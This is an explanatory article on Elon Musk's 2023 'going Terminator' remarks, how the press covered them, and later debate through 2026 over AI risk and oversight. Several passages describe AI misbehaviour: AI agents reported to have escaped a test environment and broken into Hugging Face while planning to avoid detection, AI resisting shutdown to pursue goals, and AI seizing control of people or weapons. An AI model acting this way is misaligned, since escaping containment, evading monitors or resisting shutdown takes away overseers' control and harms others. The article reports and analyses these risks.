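# Elon Musk's "going Terminator" interview at the Wall Street Journal CEO Council Summit, May 2023

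## The interview and how the press reported it

On 23 May 2023, Elon Musk gave an interview to Thorold Barker of The Wall Street Journal at the newspaper's CEO Council Summit in London. Discussing artificial intelligence, Musk said it had a small but non-zero chance of annihilating humanity. He called this "going Terminator", after the films in which a military AI turns on its makers. He also asked for a government committee to watch AI companies and argued that Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft needed a large rival.

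At the time of the interview, Musk ran the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the social network Twitter, now called X. Earlier that month he had announced that Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive, would take over as Twitter's chief executive while he kept charge of products and technology. He had also co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left it in 2018. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in April he had registered his own AI company, X.AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk teases new AI project*.

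The summit gives chief executives two days of interviews with the Journal's editors and off-the-record sessions among themselves. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, lists Barker as the paper's editor for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The speakers in the same listing include the governor of the Bank of England, the British chancellor, the US treasury secretary, the heads of Barclays and UBS, and Colin Murdoch, the chief business officer of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and one of the two incumbents Musk wanted someone to challenge.

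Musk appeared in the opening session by video link, though some coverage could suggest he was there in person, since reporters wrote of him "speaking at" the summit in London. The Press Association's story, which ran as LBC's *Elon Musk claims governments could create ‘drone wars’ with AI developments* (2023), mentions the video link, and Qwoted marks both him and the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, as "(Online)". A preview, Teslarati's *Elon Musk to participate in Wall Street Journal’s CEO Council Summit*, also described the appearance as virtual and gave the start time as 2 p.m. Eastern, or 7 p.m. in London.

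Musk gave the interview at a time when a chief executive could talk about human extinction at a business conference without seeming especially eccentric. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March. On 16 May, a week before the interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. On 30 May, a week after the interview, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the field's most cited scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some commentators suspected that the companies were engaging in public relations or trying to shape regulation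 in their own favour.

Discussion of the interview relies on three terms. A large language model is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language; GPT-4 is one, and ChatGPT is a product built on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, though definitions vary and forecasters often mean different things by it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Reporters in 2023 sometimes confused AI terms. Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI* presented Musk's forecast for AGI as a forecast for "artificial generative intelligence", which mixes up AGI with generative AI, the usual name for systems that produce text or images. Generative AI was already on the market, so a reader who took the phrase literally would have thought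 it was still years away.

### The rest of the conversation

AI was one of many subjects that evening, and its dangers were only part of that discussion. Musk ran several companies and was speaking to people who run companies, so much of the talk was about business. He said Tesla would probably choose the site of a new factory by the end of the year, and when Barker asked whether India was interesting, he answered "Absolutely". Reuters reported this exchange in *Tesla to pick location for new factory this year, Musk says* (2023). He also said he had told Tesla's board whom he would recommend as his successor if something happened to him, which InsideEVs reported in *Musk Has Tesla Succession Plan, Board Aware Of His Recommendation*. Musk had dismissed much of Twitter's staff, and he said that many of those people had not seemed to add much value and that other companies could make deep cuts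 too. Rella's *Elon Musk Gets Brutally Honest About Twitter Job Cuts* covered these remarks for the magazine Entrepreneur.

The biggest political news was Musk's statement that he would interview Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, live on Twitter the next day, and that DeSantis had "quite an announcement to make". Fortune (2023) took this as apparent confirmation that DeSantis would launch a campaign for the 2024 presidential election. Musk added that he was not planning to endorse any candidate at that time, as DW's *Ron DeSantis* (2023) reported. He also talked about Mars and the temperament people would need for the journey.

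Extinction was only one of the AI topics Musk discussed. He expected governments to use AI first for weapons, and he predicted that wars between advanced countries would be drone wars. He worried about networks of fake accounts swaying public opinion, and said this was why Twitter was moving towards paid subscriptions. He also expected great material abundance if things went well.

### The surviving record

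The fullest record of the interview is the video. InsideEVs directed its readers to the whole interview on video, and Armstrong's *Musk Reveals Tesla Will Announce a New Factory This Year* embedded a recording. The Wall Street Journal published a news report on the day of the interview and later made podcast episodes from the conversation. It titled one episode with a question about whether AI will annihilate humanity. Another, *Elon Musk Opens Up About His Hopes and Challenges for Twitter* (2023), came out on 24 May and runs just over nine minutes. Its description mentions advertisers, free speech and interviews with presidential candidates, but not AI.

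The Journal seems to have published no full transcript of Barker's interview, so Musk's remarks survive in the recording and in the sentences reporters quoted. By contrast, the business channel CNBC published a complete but unofficial transcript of David Faber's interview with Musk, which took place a week before the summit, on the day of Altman's testimony (CNBC, 2023).

Those sentences differ slightly between outlets. Axios quoted Musk as saying that OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft "seems to work very well", while Fortune and Business Insider had "fairly well". Fox Business reported that he predicted an "era of abundance", and Axios an "age" of it. His comparison of superintelligence to a genie appears in a longer and a shorter form, and the Press Association's version of his warning that AI might eliminate or constrain humanity is barely grammatical. Reporters were presumably transcribing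 quickly by ear, and Musk tends to restart his sentences. Most of the differences are harmless, but they are a reason to treat any single printed wording as approximate, including that of the Terminator line.

### How the outlets handled the AI remarks

The Journal's news report led with Musk's proposed AI rival to Google and Microsoft. Two sites that summarised it kept that emphasis in their headlines, PYMNTS with *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Third Horse’ in Google-Microsoft AI Race* and OnMSFT with *Elon Musk sets forth a competitive stance against Google and Microsoft* (2023). Axios, reporting from the event, also opened with the new company. The choice makes sense as news judgment, because Musk had been warning about AI for years. InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?* quotes him telling Faber on 16 May, in nearly the same words he used at the summit, that the chance of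 AI destroying humanity was small but not zero. His hint that Tesla and Twitter might work with X.AI as Microsoft worked with OpenAI was newer and more useful to investors in any of those companies.

Other newsrooms emphasized Musk's warnings about AI, but they chose different ones. Fox Business opened with the risk that advanced AI "either eliminates or constrains humanity's growth". Business Insider's *Elon Musk says it's not impossible for AI to control humanity* (2023) concentrated on the milder possibility, that AI takes charge of people for their own safety as a kind of "uber-nanny". The Press Association led with weapons. Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival*, put "going Terminator" in a Fortune headline, between the search rival and the flight to Mars. Fortune later corrected her story because the first version said Musk had discussed remote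 work at the summit. He had discussed it with CNBC the week before, so someone probably confused the two interviews.

Most of what Musk said about extinction is in two short remarks. In one he referred to The Terminator, and in the other he gave a rough estimate of the risk: "It's a small likelihood of annihilating humanity, but it's not zero." Press reports often quoted one without the other, though Business 2 Community, a business news site included in the table, quoted both.

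| Outlet | Wording of the Terminator remark | "Small likelihood" quoted? |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash, for Fortune | "non-zero chance of it going Terminator" | Yes |
| Business 2 Community | "non-zero chance", "going full 'Terminator'" | Yes |
| Fox Business | "non-zero chance", "going full 'Terminator'" | No |
| Axios | "not zero chance" of AI going "Terminator" | No |
| Business Insider | Absent | Yes |
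| PYMNTS | Absent | Yes |
| OnMSFT | Absent | Yes |
| LBC (Press Association) | Absent | No |

The missing qualifier matters more than the extra "full" in two of the versions, which adds little but colour. A one-in-a-million chance and an even chance are both "non-zero", and a reader who sees that word next to the name of a film about killer robots will probably not picture the lower figure. Axios paired the two without indicating the size of the chance, although it also included Musk's prediction of abundance "assuming that we're in a benign AI scenario". PYMNTS and OnMSFT, which both drew on the Journal's report, include the qualifier but don't mention the film. This suggests that the Journal's report did the same, though summaries are weak evidence of what an article left out.

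Fox Business ran the broadest story of the group, covering weapons, the forecast for AGI, the rival company, the pause letter, the proposed committee and the hope of abundance. It also printed Musk's reassurance that he did not think AI would try to destroy all of humanity, but that "it might put us under strict controls". The story gave readers a fair idea of what he expected, but it left out the one sentence in which he called the risk small, so they could not tell how likely he thought it was.

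Someone who read only one report could miss a lot. Neither Axios nor Business Insider mentioned the oversight committee. Prakash covered the committee, the pause letter, the rival to OpenAI and both extinction remarks, but left out the scenario of AI controlling people, which was Business Insider's whole story. The Press Association covered drone wars and fake accounts, but didn't mention that Musk wanted to compete with OpenAI or that he had put any odds on extinction.

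The headlines also obscured the order of Musk's argument. According to Fox Business, Barker asked about an AI scenario that kept Musk up at night, and Musk described the one with strict controls. In that account, he added the Terminator remark as a concession about something he thought unlikely.

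## What Musk said about the danger, and how it has held up

Musk described three ways advanced AI could turn out. According to Fox Business, he expected an age of abundance, in which AI does so much of the work that people can have almost anything they want, but said AI "might" also take charge of people and impose strict controls for their safety. He told Barker that the likelihood of annihilation was small. Musk didn't rank the three himself, so this order, from most to least likely, is based on his wording.

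Musk's forecast of abundance assumed that AI would be benign, which makes it less bold than it sounds. If AI can do nearly all work and does what people want, abundance more or less follows. The open question is whether it will do what people want. On CNBC a week earlier, he had said there was a "strong probability" that AI would make life much better. He also told Faber that the good outcome bothered him. If an AI could do his job better than he could, he wasn't sure why he should give up time with friends and family to build companies, and he needed a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated.

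At the summit, Musk compared superintelligence to a genie, saying that a genie that can grant any wish can do anything and is therefore dangerous. On CNBC he had used the same comparison for the good case, a "magic genie situation" in which people can ask the AI for whatever they like. The same power that would bring abundance could also do harm. Genie stories are also often about a badly worded wish, which is close to what many AI safety researchers worry about.

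### The Terminator and the uber-nanny

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI network called Skynet decides that people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and builds machines to hunt the survivors. Musk's reference to the film quickly conveys to a general audience that AI might kill everyone. But it also suggests that the machines would do it out of hostility, which most safety researchers don't assume.

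Their usual argument is that developers train an AI system towards a goal they can specify or measure, which only approximates what they want. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal makes small mistakes, but a very capable one, even without any hostility towards people, may find ways of reaching the goal that nobody thought to forbid, and some of those could be disastrous. It would also have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

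Musk's other bad outcome, the "uber-nanny", is closer to this, since its motive would be "the safety of all the humans", as Business Insider quoted him. If developers gave a powerful AI the goal of protecting people from injury and it took that goal literally, it would have a reason to ban driving, drinking and mountain climbing, which all injure people. Jack Williamson used this premise in his 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots built to guard people from harm leave them with nothing they are allowed to do. The goal is nearly right, but it causes damage because it leaves out other things, such as freedom.

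The uber-nanny scenario makes the problem sound milder than researchers think it is. It results from giving an AI a goal that leaves out freedom, and the same kind of omission could lead to extinction if the goal left out human survival. Once an AI had taken control, people might be unable to correct it, whatever its goal was, so many researchers consider a permanent loss of control a catastrophe comparable to extinction, even if everyone survives.

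Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks these fears are badly mistaken. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people connect intelligence with a wish to dominate because the two go together in humans, a social species whose ancestors competed for status, food and mates. AI has no such history, they argued, so it would not want to dominate unless someone built in that wish. LeCun has also argued that large language models understand too little of the physical world, and plan too poorly, to lead to human-level AI. He expects that as systems become more capable, engineers will gradually make them safe, as they did with jet engines.

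This is a good argument against Skynet but a weaker one against the uber-nanny, which needs no wish to dominate because it takes control to achieve a goal its designers chose. LeCun answers that designers would also build in limits on how the system may pursue its goals. He and the safety researchers disagree mainly about whether such limits would hold in a system more capable than the people who wrote them. His doubts about language models have held up less well, since agents built on these models can now plan and finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

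Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made a similar point about engineering in September 2026. He said AI safety was above all an engineering problem, and that the task was to build the technology safely rather than slow the whole industry down, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he has a commercial interest in avoiding a slowdown.

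### What "non-zero" leaves out

Almost anyone in this debate can accept that the chance of annihilation is not zero. Both LeCun and someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years could accept it without changing their minds. They disagree about how large the chance is.

In his CNBC interview, Musk had shown how little the phrase conveys. Discussing the 2020 presidential election, he told Faber that fraud among 100 million votes would never be zero, but that there had been too little to change the result. He later said that the chance of AI destroying humanity was also "not zero", but he wanted people to act on that risk.

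Some arithmetic shows how much the size matters. There are roughly 8 billion people, and multiplying that number by the chance of extinction gives the expected number of deaths:

- at 0.1%, 8 million;
- at 1%, 80 million;
- at 20%, 1.6 billion.

Expected deaths are a way to compare an unlikely disaster with more ordinary ones. These figures aren't forecasts, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. The lowest is slightly more than the roughly seven million Covid-19 deaths that countries have reported to the World Health Organization, and the highest is 200 times the lowest. Someone who believed the risk was 0.1% might ask for research and monitoring and otherwise let the companies carry on, while someone who believed it was 20% would find it hard to justify building the technology at all.

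An obvious objection to putting a number on the risk of extinction is that nobody can know it. In September 2026 Musk gave SpaceX's launch tower a 50% to 60% or better chance of catching the Starship spacecraft on the first attempt, according to the partial transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. He could point to the previous flight, on which the ship had practised the landing over the ocean, and the attempt will soon test his forecast. By contrast, nobody has a record of past civilisations that built superintelligence and how many of them survived. A figure for extinction is therefore a judgment, and two well-informed people can differ a hundredfold with little evidence to settle it.

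The usual reply is that people have to make decisions anyway, and a government that does nothing about the risk is in effect estimating that it is negligible. This justifies only rough ranges, and it doesn't make "15%" meaningful in the way that a weather forecast is. Often it is enough to ask how low the chance would have to be before a safety measure stopped being worthwhile. If a measure is worthwhile at 0.1%, nobody has to settle whether the real figure is 1% or 20%. Musk took roughly this position in May 2023, when he called the chance small but still wanted to do whatever people could think of to reduce it.

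### From "small" to 10–20%

Musk's estimate stayed the same for a few months. On 13 September 2023, after a closed meeting on AI at the US Capitol, he told reporters there was an "above zero" chance that AI would "kill us all". "I think the chance is low," he added, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023).

In March 2024 Musk began to put numbers on the danger, telling the Abundance Summit, a conference for entrepreneurs, that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. That October he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that the chance "that it goes bad" could be 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, noted that Musk's own AI company was reportedly trying to raise billions of dollars at the time.

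In September 2026, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said on the television programme The View that Musk had given him the same range, a 10% to 20% probability of AI wiping out humanity. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) also reported that Musk had said it might happen in "5 to 10 years". Cruz was recalling an earlier conversation from his podcast, so his remark doesn't show what Musk thought that September.

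Musk does not seem to have explained the rise. It may be smaller than it looks, since a person could call a 10% chance "small" or "low". "Goes bad" is also broader than annihilation and could include the uber-nanny. But the wording can't explain the whole rise, because the figures he gave in March 2024 and to Cruz were about the end of humanity. The closest he has come to giving a reason is agreeing with Hinton, which suggests that he took the number from Hinton rather than working it out himself. He also hasn't said why the range stayed the same from 2024 to 2026 while the models became far more capable.

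Musk gave no time limit in Riyadh, which matters because a 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years is much more alarming than the same chance over the next five centuries. If his range covers ten years and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is between about 1% and 2.2%. The lower figure is roughly the chance that a 60-year-old American will die in a given year. Musk's range is high by the standards of most technologies, but some people who work on the problem give similar estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10%, 澎湃新闻 reported.

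### Losing control

By July 2026 Musk was more definite about humans losing control than about extinction. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He thought they were unlikely to be in control, according to the partial transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He compared humans to chimpanzees, which nobody would expect to be in charge of a far more intelligent species.

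At the summit, Musk said AI might take control if things went wrong. Three years later he expected it to, but still called abundance the most likely outcome, so he now seems to think people will live well under AI control. In the published part of the interview he didn't say whether such an AI would restrict people as the uber-nanny would, or what would keep it benign once nobody could overrule it. His chimpanzee comparison isn't encouraging, since chimpanzees are endangered, largely because of humans. The comparison is also open to dispute, and LeCun has pointed out that leaders often direct staff more intelligent than themselves, though the gap Musk has in mind is much wider than any between two people.

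Minton Beddoes also asked Musk whether he still believed in a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. He had already told her the risk was "not zero", and this time he talked about the heat death of the universe. The website's summary of the interview presents 10% to 20% as his current view, but in the published exchange the number comes from her question.

Musk's attitude to the risk has changed more clearly than his estimate of it. In 2023 he wanted to reduce the danger. When he presented xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later he told Minton Beddoes that he had decided to look on the bright side because he saw no way to stop AI, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. We can infer little about the odds from his calm,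 because giving up on preventing a danger does not make it less likely.

*Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that The Economist recorded that interview just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident doesn't resemble any of Musk's three outcomes. Its cause is closest to that of the uber-nanny, because the agents did harm while trying to succeed on a test their developers had set, with no apparent hostility towards people, although they weren't trying to protect anyone. The incident also weakens LeCun's reassurance somewhat, since the agents broke into another company's systems without an evolved wish to dominate.

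At the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, Musk said in September that the agents' recorded reasoning showed them planning how to avoid detection. He also said that any sufficiently intelligent model seemed to try to escape its limits, a claim that goes well beyond what a handful of incidents can show. He said that AI was now very dangerous and that the risk might grow exponentially as models improved.

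The host then asked how hacking could kill everyone, and Musk suggested that an AI might gain control of military systems and launch weapons. When the host objected that such systems aren't connected to the internet, Musk answered that they probably still get occasional software updates. This is the closest he comes in 李's transcript to describing how the Terminator outcome might happen, and he doesn't explain why an AI would launch the weapons.

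Musk gave no new odds in that transcript. 澎湃新闻 quotes him as mocking companies that talk about a 10% chance of destroying humanity while selling shares to investors, but 李 attributes that remark to the host. *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması* (Topçu, 2026), published on a Turkish news site, reports that Musk joked about the danger, saying he didn't want to disappoint anyone but we would all die one day anyway. In October he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that AI might be an existential threat and that he could do nothing to stop it. He chose to take part because that was more interesting than watching, and because he might be able to steer AI in a safer direction, according to Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026).

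### Weapons and the AGI forecast

Musk's expectation that governments would first use AI in weapons was partly out of date when he said it. The Pentagon had been running Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage, since 2017, and governments were also using AI for civilian jobs such as recognising faces at borders. His expectation was more reasonable as a prediction about where governments would put their effort. The danger it describes is people using AI against other people, which could happen without AI escaping human control. But the route to catastrophe that Musk described at the All-In Summit becomes easier to imagine as governments connect more weapons to AI.

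His forecast for AGI is easier to check. He said it was three to six years away, or between May 2026 and May 2029. Fox Business reported that he also likened superintelligence to a black hole and said people were arguably already at its "event horizon." The forecast sounded early in 2023 because AI researchers in surveys still typically expected AGI to be decades away.

The forecast looks much better now. In late 2026 AI systems solve famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. On the usual definition, AGI has arguably arrived, or nearly has. Someone with a stricter definition could reply that these systems still fail at many jobs a competent employee would finish, and are less reliable at controlling robots. The window has two and a half years left, so the forecast has a good chance of coming true under most definitions.

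Musk's more specific forecasts have held up less well. In October 2024 he said that AI would be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and everything all humans can do combined about three years after that. The first deadline passed in October 2026 without such a system. The second forecast implied a date of 2028 or 2029, but in July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, or around 2031, two or three years later than he had first predicted.

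Musk has a history of missed predictions. In the CNBC interview of May 2023, he said it looked as though Tesla's cars would become fully autonomous that year, but they didn't. When Faber reminded him of earlier missed dates, Musk blamed "somewhat of a pathological optimism".

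## His proposal for government oversight

Musk proposed a government body he called an insight committee. It would first see what AI companies were building, then learn enough to judge the risks, and only then propose safety rules. Prakash describes it as state-run, and Business 2 Community reports that Musk wanted both government officials and outside experts on it.

Press reports of the interview give few other details. Musk doesn't seem to have said whether the committee could compel companies to disclose their work, which models it would monitor, what penalty a company would face for ignoring its rules, or what one country's committee could do about AI built in another. He also doesn't seem to have said who would choose the experts, which was a hard question in 2023 because many of the people who best understood the most capable models worked for the companies that made them. His description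 would fit a committee with or without the power to demand test results, but one without it would probably learn only what companies wanted it to know.

### Insight before oversight

Musk had wanted similar oversight for years. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a rare case in which governments had to regulate before the harm occurred, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017). In remarks quoted by Roca News, he said that usually a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later the government sets up an agency. That works tolerably well for cars and food, because society survives the accidents and can learn from them.

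He also told the governors that he didn't expect companies to slow down by themselves, because if one paused to check that its AI was safe, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. He said a regulator therefore had to make every company pause together. This is a good argument for binding rules, because a committee that could only observe and make proposals would leave companies under the same competitive pressure.

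Less than three weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call, Musk asked for less. He said the government should at least have "insight", as distinct from oversight, so that officials could find out what was going on and then decide which rules would protect the public. He added that he didn't want to stop the development of AI. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) presented this as an attempt to tone down his message, which Mark Zuckerberg and others had criticised. At the summit, Musk proposed much the same idea, with a committee to carry it out.

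According to Musk, his lobbying began even earlier. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman (2023) notes in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. Only Musk has described what he said about AI, but the story is plausible because he was already warning the public about AI by then.

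Around the launch of xAI in July 2023, Musk said policymakers should spend a few years learning about the technology before they moved to oversight, NBC San Diego reported. He had forecast at the summit that AGI was three to six years away, so on that schedule the first rules might have arrived at about the same time as AGI. He also liked the idea of an industry body similar to the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood trade group behind American film ratings.

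### Fake accounts and the $8 subscription

Musk meant the committee to address future dangers, but he thought one danger was already close, which was people using AI to manipulate public opinion. He told Barker that social media was one of the first places where people had to be careful about this. According to Axios, he also warned about AI's use in coming elections. He had raised a similar worry with the governors in 2017, but then he imagined an AI starting a war on its own with fake news and forged emails.

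Before language models, anyone who wanted thousands of convincing fake people online had to pay staff to write their posts. A model can write endless different posts for very little money, so the accounts make up more of the cost. Musk wanted to make accounts expensive. He said it was "10,000 times harder" to create an account with a phone number from a credible carrier, a credit card and a small monthly fee.

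Twitter's subscription cost $8 a month in the United States, so a million fake accounts would cost $96 million a year, which would ruin most spammers.

Musk probably used the figure of 10,000 to mean "much harder". If he meant money, a fake account without the $8 subscription would have to cost less than a tenth of a cent. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from dealers for 2 to 10 cents each. The first month's $8 fee is 80 to 400 times those prices. The phone and card checks also add some difficulty.

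But a government that wants to influence an election can afford the fee, and it doesn't need a million accounts. During the 2016 presidential campaign, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media. The wider project had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month, according to a 2018 US indictment. Twitter linked 3,814 accounts to the agency, and subscriptions for all of them would have cost about $30,500 a month, or 2.4% of that budget. The card check might not have stopped the agency either, since, according to the indictment, its staff also opened payment accounts with stolen American identities.

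Payment also doesn't show that an account is honest. The day before the summit, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices briefly dipped. One account that shared it had a subscriber's blue tick and posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The fee also has little effect unless readers mostly see paying accounts, and that would reduce the reach of people who can't afford it or can't safely link a phone number to their opinions.

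Musk had a commercial reason to favour subscriptions. He had told CNBC a week earlier that his takeover had added about $1.5 billion in debt payments, at a time when Twitter was losing cash. If that was an annual figure, Twitter would have needed nearly 16 million subscribers at $8 a month to cover it. The fee probably does deter cheap spam, but it also brings in revenue, whereas hiring more people to find fake accounts would only cost money.

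### From insight to a referee

In September 2023, Musk attended a closed Senate forum on AI in Washington. Fortune (2023) reported that when Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, everyone in the room raised a hand. Musk told reporters that it was important to have "a referee", which went further than insight because a referee can penalise players. SiliconANGLE reported that he supported a new government agency.

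*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) quotes a person in the room who said Musk told senators to worry about "deeper AI", not self-driving cars. The distinction fits his view that AI, unlike car accidents, could end civilisation. His advice also steered the senators' concern away from a technology that Tesla was developing. *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (Communications Daily, 2023) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to a closed forum for technology billionaires.

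That November, Musk repeated the comparison on stage with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, after an international summit on AI safety. He said regulation "will be annoying", but that experience had shown that "having a referee is a good thing". *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) reports that he also praised Sunak for inviting China.

In August 2024, Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, which is the best evidence that he meant his call for oversight. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill. Musk called supporting it a tough decision, and it would probably have applied to his own company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed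 it in September.

Musk's AI company, xAI, has been less keen on disclosure. In December 2025 it sued California over a different law, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Disclosing information to a government committee in confidence is different from publishing it, but every company the committee visited would have raised the same objection.

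### Rivals as reviewers

By July 2026 Musk wanted AI companies to inspect each other, a plan he explained in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The leading companies would hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety. Before releasing a model far more capable than existing ones, a company would give its competitors a week or two to test it over the internet, without giving them a copy. If the competitors found a serious danger and the developer refused to deal with it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release.

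Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, and its voluntary reviews could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis had talked with Musk for hours before publishing the plan. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reported that Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part as well.

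Musk wanted to keep officials out of the first review because, he said, someone in government who lacks "a deep technical understanding" would find it hard to know whether a company should release a model. Yet the first job of the committee he had proposed three years earlier, in 2023, was to give officials that understanding through a few years of study.

Musk could fairly reply that Washington had wasted the time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when Musk was one of his closest advisers. The federal centre for testing AI has changed its name twice and still belongs to the Commerce Department, as Kornbluh notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). Britain did better by paying for expertise. Its AI Security Institute, founded in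 2023, hired researchers from leading AI companies and has tested some of their models before release.

The 2026 plan also depends on that expertise at its last step. Suppose OpenAI warns the White House that a new xAI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and xAI answers that OpenAI only wants to delay a competitor. Officials would have to decide which company was right, and they couldn't do that well without the knowledge Musk thinks they lack.

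Still, competitors already have the skills to review each other's work, could start within weeks, and have a motive to look hard for faults. A government committee might take years to recruit people with those skills, but it would answer to the public and have nothing to gain from a release or a delay.

Musk's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to it. Musk said that Amazon, not an official, had noticed the danger and called the White House. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic itself had at first refused to release Mythos publicly because of its ability to find flaws. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary rival would behave.

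### Capture, collusion and trade secrets

The main objection to the committee Musk proposed in 2023 is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. A committee that needs experts from industry is vulnerable to this, and costly rules can keep smaller competitors out. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused people who warn about AI of following a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. Regulatory capture does not fully explain Musk's motives, because he was asking for regulation years before he founded xAI.

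Letting companies review their rivals' models gives them even more influence. Each reviewer would gain from delaying a competitor, so it might exaggerate a danger. But each would soon need the others to approve its own model, so they might all learn to be lenient. Musk expects competitors to keep each other honest, but he doesn't explain why they would be less tempted to be lenient than to exaggerate.

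In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed common safety standards for the leading companies and an antitrust waiver so that they could agree on them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). His objection also applies to Musk's plan, because regular calls between competitors about when to release products are the kind of contact antitrust law is meant to police.

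Musk defended the plan by pointing again to film ratings. Those ratings come from a board of parents, not from other studios. The studios' trade association employs the parents, who have no other ties to the industry. This arrangement is closer to what Hassabis proposed.

Companies would also have to trust each other with unreleased models. A competitor could use its test period to collect a model's answers and train its own system on them, a practice known as distillation. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" done this with OpenAI's models, according to Awesome Agents Weekly's *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*. The developer could read the test questions and train the model to pass them. Running the test inside a sealed part of a computer chip could in principle protect both companies, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains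 that this becomes difficult when the model and the grading software both contain trade secrets, because neither side will show the other its code.

Musk's proposal has partial precedents. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the flaws they found, but the models were already public, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported. Several large companies also share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. xAI wasn't a member when Musk made his proposal, so he could have started the regular calls by joining.

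At the All-In Summit in September, Musk suggested a shared set of tests that American and Chinese companies could run on each other's models, Abdullahi reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan* (2026). The other companies turned him down, according to the German report *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman instead promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Those evaluators could also watch a model during development, since a review just before release would be too late for incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the access is voluntary, so a company can withdraw it.

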